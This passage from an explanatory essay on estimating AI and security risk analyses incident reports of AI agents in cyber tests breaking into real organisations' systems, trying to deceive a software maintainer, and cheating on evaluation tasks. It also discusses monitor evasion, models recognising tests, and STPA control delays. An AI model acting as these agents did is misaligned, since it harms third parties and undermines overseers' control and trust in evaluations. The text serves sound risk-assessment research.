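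Defenders can use estimates of the effort an attack takes without knowing the probability of an attempt. *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities* (Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt, 2022) adapted one such measure for the systems that control power and water supplies, to help operators decide which weaknesses to deal with first. Defenders can also compare the resources an attack requires with what the attacker would gain, as cryptographers do when they judge whether a code is strong enough. But Olovsson and colleagues note that the reward may be revenge, curiosity or personal satisfaction, so a defender can misjudge how much an attacker would put into an attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face put enormous effort into looking for clues about a scoring program, and those clues would have been worthless to almost anyone else.

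The effort needed for a breach depends on the attacker as well as the defences. For AI systems, an estimate of this effort may be out of date by the time the next model is released, as results from the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network showed.

### Choosing by the worst case

A defender may not need any probabilities to choose between defences. In their two-port example, Brown and Cox give the number of deaths a successful attack would cause for each combination of attack and defence.

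| Defence | Deaths if A is attacked | Deaths if B is attacked | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A heavily | 100,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Protect B heavily | 1 million | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Split the money | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

If the defender assumes that any attack will succeed, she can find the worst case in each row and choose the row where it is smallest:

best defence = the d that minimises max over a of L(d, a),

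where L(d, a) is the loss from attack a under defence d. She should split the money. The answer is the same if she counts the original chances of success, 30% for an attack on A and 60% for one on B. The worst expected tolls are then 600,000 if she protects A, 300,000 if she protects B and 120,000 if she splits the money.

The defender often knows something about the attacker, but not enough to settle on a single probability. Brown and Cox propose that she consider every attack probability that fits what she knows, called an uncertainty set, and choose the defence with the smallest maximum expected loss over that set. Suppose she is sure that the attacker prefers B and that the chance of an attack on A is no more than q. If attacks always succeed, the expected loss from protecting only B is at most 100,000 + 900,000q lives. This maximum is less than 200,000 only if q is below 1/9, or about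 11%. So she only needs to know whether she can rule out a chance of an attack on A above about 11%.

The rule can be too cautious. Suppose that splitting the money reduced deaths only to 900,000 in either city. The rule would still recommend splitting, because that would still have the smallest worst case. Compared with protecting B, splitting would save 100,000 lives in an attack on A but lose 800,000 more in an attack on B. Few people would accept that without strong reasons to expect an attack on A.

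The rule can also be useless when no defence works against one of the attacks. If the attacker had a third option, C, that would kill a million people whatever the defender did, every row would have the same worst case. One remedy is to choose the defence with the smallest maximum regret, which is decision theorists' term for how much worse a result is than the best defence could have achieved against the same attack. Protecting either port heavily has a maximum regret of 900,000 lives, and splitting the money has a maximum regret of 100,000. Attack C adds no regret, because no defence would reduce its death toll. Neither rule accounts for attacks missing from the table.

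Brown and Cox recommend calculating how well a system keeps working when damaged, instead of having experts guess where an attack is likely. On a power grid, they argue, it matters less whether someone attacks a substation than whether losing it would cause a wide blackout, like the accidental one in the northeastern United States in 2003. The operator can simulate the loss of each substation without knowing whether a storm or a saboteur would cause it. The operator can also simulate losing several at once, but there are soon too many combinations to check. A grid with 1,000 substations has about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion groups of four.

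### Misconfigured tests

Many deliberate breaches begin with someone else's mistake. For example, a thief may enter through a door that an employee forgot to lock. Littlewood and colleagues separate the origin of a weakness from the way it leads to a breach, and either can be accidental or intentional. They think ordinary reliability methods work for accidental breaches, but they warn that no single model can cover both accidental and intentional breaches unless someone knows how attackers' effort varies over time.

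In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet from tests run with an outside partner, Irregular, and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other.

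Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. This looks like an accident rate, but it combines the mistake with the use that a model made of it:

P(breach) = P(open connection) × P(breach given open connection).

Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had an open connection. If 1% did, or about 1,410, a model broke into a real system in 0.4% of the runs where it could. If only 60 did, the figure is 10%. The six runs in which a model did so are also not all independent, since four came from the same test scenario and affected the same organisation.

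The company could measure the rate of open connections directly. If it inspected 500 test environments and found five with an unintended connection, the rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The people who set up the network weren't reacting to anything Claude did, so their past mistakes are a reasonable guide to future ones until the procedures change. Those procedures should change soon, because Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records and has promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its partners.

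The models' behaviour is much harder to reduce to a rate. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 came to recognise that it was attacking a real company, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, then convinced itself that the internet wasn't real. It released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped on its own when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, so it may not mean that newer models behave better. But the three models responded differently to the same kind of mistake, depending on what each believed.

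In two of the three scenarios, the models turned to outside systems after having trouble reaching the intended target. An open connection may therefore be more dangerous in a test that has another fault.

How to classify these incidents depends partly on what "escape" means. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment. Anthropic says the models used an open path, did not deliberately try to escape and pursued only the goal they had been given. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which seems a fair description of the cause. Still, a model that looks for another target when it cannot reach the first is choosing its actions based on what it learns about its surroundings, whether or not it knows that it has left the test.

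Fréchet's upper limit doesn't require an estimate of how likely models are to attempt a breach. A breach through an open connection can happen only where a connection has been left open. If that happens by mistake in 1% of environments, at most 1% can have a breach of this kind, even if every model uses every opportunity. The limit assumes that the model can't cause the mistake, for instance by persuading an engineer to change a setting. It also doesn't cover other routes, such as the previously unknown software flaw that OpenAI's models exploited.

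Nobody yet has an incident rate for the whole industry. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern. Disclosures are also a poor basis for a count, because they depend on who looks for incidents. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

A low rate of mistakes may not be enough for a company that runs many tests. With 500 environments and a 1% chance of an open connection in each, the chance of at least one open connection is over 99%, if the mistakes are independent. If a second team checks every connection before a test begins and misses one open connection in ten, the rate falls to 0.1% and the chance of at least one open connection falls to 39%. The model does not affect either figure as long as it can't influence the engineers or the check.

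## What current AI risk assessments put numbers on

Nobody can count AI catastrophes that have not happened, so assessments of them combine frequencies, conditional risks and experts' judgements. Frequencies come from counting events, such as how often a developer's engineers leave a connection open. Conditional risks apply only if a stated kind of attempt or fault has occurred. Readers cannot tell from a final figure of 1% which of these went into it.

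### Scenarios of human misuse

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a method with six steps, which they developed on cyberattacks by people who use AI:

1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
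3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose evidence about what AI can do, such as scores on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

Suppose that 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, that 10% of attempts succeed and that each success causes $2 million of damage. The expected damage is 50 × 4 × 0.1 × $2 million = $40 million a year. If AI raised the number of attempts to six per group and the success rate to 15%, the expected damage would rise to $90 million a year. The extra $50 million is called uplift in this method.

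Each expert separately estimates a most likely value and a range for each quantity, then revises the estimates after the experts discuss their reasons. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each quantity from these ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The output might be a 20% chance of more than $100 million of damage in a year. This result reflects the experts' uncertainty, but the simulation can't correct an error they share.

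The table lists possible sources for each quantity when the hazard is a criminal and when it is an AI system acting on its own.

| Quantity | Human attackers | An AI system acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Frequency from crime records, adjusted by judgement | Number of copies, which the developer knows, but copies are not independent |
| Attempts per attacker per year | Frequency from crime records, adjusted by judgement | Judgement, except for minor misbehaviour |
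| Success at each stage | Conditional risk, from tests and experts | Conditional risk, from tests in which the system may hold back |
| Damage from a success | Frequency of past losses of each size | Judgement for any catastrophe |

The first two quantities together give the attempt rate. Criminals are numerous and leave records, so their attempt rate may be fairly steady, like that of payment fraud. Murray and colleagues also intend the method to cover loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

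Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, argue that every stage of such a calculation fails for loss of control. There is no established way to divide loss of control into steps, tests of what models tend to do are immature, and no catastrophe has happened yet. By the rule of three, no events in three years gives an upper limit of one a year, which is too high to be useful. Their objection is convincing for the yearly total but weaker for the third row of the table, because a developer can still estimate how often a particular attempt would succeed.

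### Correlated estimates and missing scenarios

Some of the sharpest criticism of these models comes from people who build them. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), including Murray, report on a workshop with 22 experts and add their own analysis.

They write that most current risk models assume their quantities are independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at the others. Suppose an attack has three stages, and experts think the chance of success at each is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, depending on how capable the next AI model is. If the simulation draws the three values independently, the average chance of completing the attack is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. If a single ability determines all three, the chance is either 0.8% or 51.2%, which averages 26%. Assuming independence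 therefore roughly halves the estimated risk, even though the experts' answers are the same in both cases.

Accounting for correlations between quantities takes more information than analysts usually have. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten quantities has 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that the guesses needed to describe the correlations may add as much uncertainty as they remove.

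Most of the models also describe a fixed moment, with one likely line of attack against one assumed defence, but real attackers and defenders respond to each other, sometimes within hours. One alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. It can represent correlations, but in its standard form the arrows can't make a loop, so it can't directly show an attacker and a defender responding to each other.

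Analysts can model only a few scenarios, so the workshop's participants thought many results might be lower bounds on the total risk. The results are lower bounds only if the estimates for the chosen scenarios aren't too high. A lower bound can still help a government choose between two defences, but it can't show that a risk is below an acceptable limit. Jackson and colleagues add that it is hardest to judge how much of the risk the scenarios cover for loss of control, which has no historical analogues.

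There are also no catastrophes to check the predictions against. Researchers can check parts of a risk model, for instance by giving novices an AI system and measuring how much better they do at one stage of an attack. They can also see whether several models rank one defence above another, even if their estimates of damage differ widely. Such agreement is useful, but models that leave out the same attacks can all rank the wrong defence higher.

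Experts are so scarce that some projects use language models as substitutes. Participants at the workshop discussed evidence that the models' estimates can closely match those of human experts. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is circular to have models estimate the danger of systems of the same kind, especially if the models become able to recognise why someone is asking.

### Ten runs in 122

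In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven AI models a security challenge, for a total of 122 runs, to compare two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. This is an observed frequency, though the test was not designed to measure it. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, and the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

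Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%) included an unsanctioned action, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. The interval covers sampling error, the difference that chance alone could make between these runs and a very long series of identical ones. It assumes that the runs were independent and equally likely to include an unsanctioned action.

AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

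| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval, if runs are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The 8.2% rate depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, just as the image classifier's accuracy depended on the proportion of cats. Without Mythos 5, the rate would have been 1 in 79, or 1.3%. With Mythos 5 alone, it would have been 20.9%.

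The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. Nobody has measured the correlation between runs, but if it were only 0.05, the 122 runs would be equivalent to about 17 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of auditors. The interval would then run from about 2% to 30%.

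AISI also found that some of the agents had faulty instructions that made the challenge appear unsolvable within its intended scope. Agents also overstepped in some runs with adequate instructions, so the faulty instructions do not explain every case. But the 8.2% figure combines both kinds of run, just as Anthropic's count of breaches reflected both an open connection and what the model did with it.

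The figure is a reasonable forecast for another 122 runs with the same models in the same proportions, the same faults in the instructions, open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI does not intend to repeat that test, because it is tightening its network controls, and it says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The figure measures how often agents acted, not how often such actions would succeed against a less careful maintainer.

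The ten runs are much stronger evidence that the behaviour can happen than evidence of how often it does. A single run is enough to disprove the assumption that models with this training would never try to deceive real people to finish a test, however wide the interval around 8.2%.

### Scoring a model that cheats

Sometimes the result depends less on the number of runs than on how evaluators score the model's conduct. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks.

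Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, completes four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the evaluator excludes the tasks on which the model cheated, the rate is four out of six, or 67%. Under these three scoring rules, Sol's time horizons were 11.3 hours, over 270 hours and 71 hours, respectively. METR did not consider the measurements robust.

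The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and more runs would not narrow the gap. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. An analyst studying what a strategic hazard could achieve has a reason to count it differently, because a model that can get around a test's rules may also be able to get around a barrier. But finding a flaw in the scoring does not show that a model could have done 270 hours' worth of skilled work. Neither the employer nor the analyst can read the answer directly from one time horizon.

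### A score for loss of control

The score that Huang and colleagues calculated for 13 models also depends on how the models behave in tests. It is the product of three parts, each running from 0 to 1 and averaging several traits, with 13 traits in all. The first part, misaligned motive, includes power-seeking, self-preservation and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The second, harmful capability, covers acting without help, cyberattacks, and knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The third, monitoring evasion, ranges from noticing a monitor to interfering with it.

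A model rated 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would get a combined score of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.112. The actual combined scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. These scores are not probabilities of failure, even in the paper's own simulations, where one model, Qwen3.5-27B, failed 32% of the time.

Averaging the traits can also hide the most dangerous one. A model that always succeeded in sabotaging its monitor but had none of the other four evasion traits would get 0.2 for evasion, the same as a model that scored 0.2 on each of the five. The first model may be far more dangerous, because a hazard that can choose its method needs only one that works.

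To test the score, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each combining one trait from each part. They decided in advance which harmful action would count as a failure in each scenario, then made 20 versions of each that differed only in surface details. The 400 cases are therefore closer to 20 distinct situations than to 400. Some of the instructions also pushed the model hard towards the harmful action. One published example includes an explicit instruction to keep a hidden copy of dangerous software. The failure rates depend on that pressure and partly measure how readily the model follows instructions.

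The correlation of 0.84 is between each model's score and its average failure rate in these cases. Both come from simulations that the same researchers designed around the same 13 traits. The result is still informative because 22 of the 29 tasks behind the score involve only questions or conversation, while the scenarios required long sequences of actions with software tools. It suggests that short, cheap tests can predict how models will rank in longer ones.

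Another difficulty is how the researchers counted failures. An older model, GPT-4.1, served as both the monitor and the judge. A case counted as a failure only if the judge found a harmful action that the monitor had missed. The judge had more information, including a list of what to look for and a full record of the tested model's tool use. Even so, if the tested model hid a harmful action from both, the case counted as safe.

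The validation is also vulnerable to models that recognise tests. A model that behaved well in both the tasks and the simulated cases because it recognised them as tests would strengthen the correlation, since its score and its failure rate would both be low. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had to use simulations, because waiting for a real loss of control would defeat the purpose.

The score was more useful for finding weaknesses. The researchers retrained Qwen3.5-27B on the three motive traits where it had scored worst, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. When they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was best at, the rate fell to 22%. Comparing the same model on the same cases gives some evidence that the changes helped, though these percentages don't predict failures in real use.

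### Ratings in words

Developers' risk reports often rate risk in words, such as "low". For example, Anthropic judged in a 2025 pilot report that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low but not completely negligible.

There are good reasons to describe risk in words instead of numbers. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, favour quantitative models but accept that numbers are not always feasible or appropriate. Participants in the workshop warned that a detailed model built on poor data can give a false sense of accuracy. Putting the risk of sabotage at 0.03% would suggest that somebody had measured it, while calling it "low" would not, and would leave room for the reasoning behind the judgement.

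But readers may disagree about what the word means. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet allies a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Vague predictions are also hard to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues note that if analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly totals stay level, someone can look for the mistake. If they predict that damage will rise "significantly", they may never learn they were wrong.

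A verbal rating can also conceal whether a risk is low because an attempt is unlikely or because an attempt would probably fail. Suppose two AI systems each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster this year. The first has a 1 in 100 chance of making an attempt, which would succeed one time in 100. The second is certain to make an attempt, but its barriers are strong enough that the attempt would succeed only one time in 10,000. A report could accurately call both risks "very low", but if the barriers failed completely, the risk from the first system would rise to 1 in 100 and the second would be certain to cause a disaster.

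Broad numerical bands are a possible compromise between a single word and a figure with two decimal places, and seem better than either. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to place the likelihood of harm in bands with stated odds, on a scale that spans many orders of magnitude. A developer could state that the chance of an attempt is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 a year, and the chance of success is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. These would still be judgements, but outsiders could see which of the two they disagreed with.

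### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed writing safety cases before training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It usually breaks that claim into smaller ones, for example, that the network is isolated and that a monitor would detect it if the system tried to leave the network.

Such an argument is hard to quantify. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Raising that to 99% would require each claim to have about a 99.9% chance of being true. If each claim has a 95% chance but nobody knows how the claims depend on one another, the chance that all ten are true could be as low as 50%, which is Fréchet's lower limit.

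Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because it doesn't try to cover every scenario or estimate how likely and severe each would be. They would use the risk model's results as evidence in the safety case. A well-argued case might show that an AI model can't get through the network but leave out the possibility that it could persuade an engineer to open a connection.

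A case written before training is also limited because there is no finished model to test. Evidence about the model's behaviour has to come from earlier models, and AISI's experience with its hardened network shows how quickly such evidence can become outdated. Evidence about barriers is less affected, because a developer can inspect network connections and measure how long its shutdown procedure takes before training starts. A more capable model may still find a flaw that the inspection missed.

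### Unsafe control actions

Some safety engineers avoid having to estimate the probability of an attempt by asking which instructions could lead to harm. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For every instruction in the diagram, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it in the wrong circumstances, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. Finally, they work out how each of these unsafe control actions could happen.

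*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) argues that STPA suits AI better than older methods designed to analyze failures of individual parts. The older methods work best when a system does not learn or adapt. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as intended but the parts interact badly.

Carlucci and colleagues applied it to a generic AI developer whose agents write some of its software. They reconstructed the developer's controls from public documents. They raise the problem of a 30-minute monitoring delay, during which an agent that acted every two seconds would take 900 actions. A correct order to stop could still arrive too late, just as the sensor inside the steel door detected intruders too late for the guards.

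A related analysis of developers' published safety policies found that they mention someone with authority to temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but no one with matching authority to restrict it. Carlucci and colleagues note that someone may have that authority without appearing in the public documents. Outsiders can't check this, but a developer could settle the question by naming the person.

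The same approach fits AISI's incident. The agents took unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July. AISI noticed unusual traffic on the 28th and stopped every run within an hour. The order to stop worked, but AISI was not monitoring the test closely enough to give it earlier. An analyst could have identified this weakness beforehand without estimating how often an agent would misbehave. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

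STPA has its own weaknesses. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Barrett and colleagues do not try to address whether a model's goals match its developers', and have not yet fully covered multi-agent or self-modifying systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through a message board they had improvised, which a diagram of the intended controls would not have included.

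The method also produces a list that does not rank its items by importance. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with probabilities for other risks. An AI developer could likewise require that a stop order always take effect within one minute. If the developer then had money for either a second monitor or a stricter network, it would need to estimate how much each would reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds.
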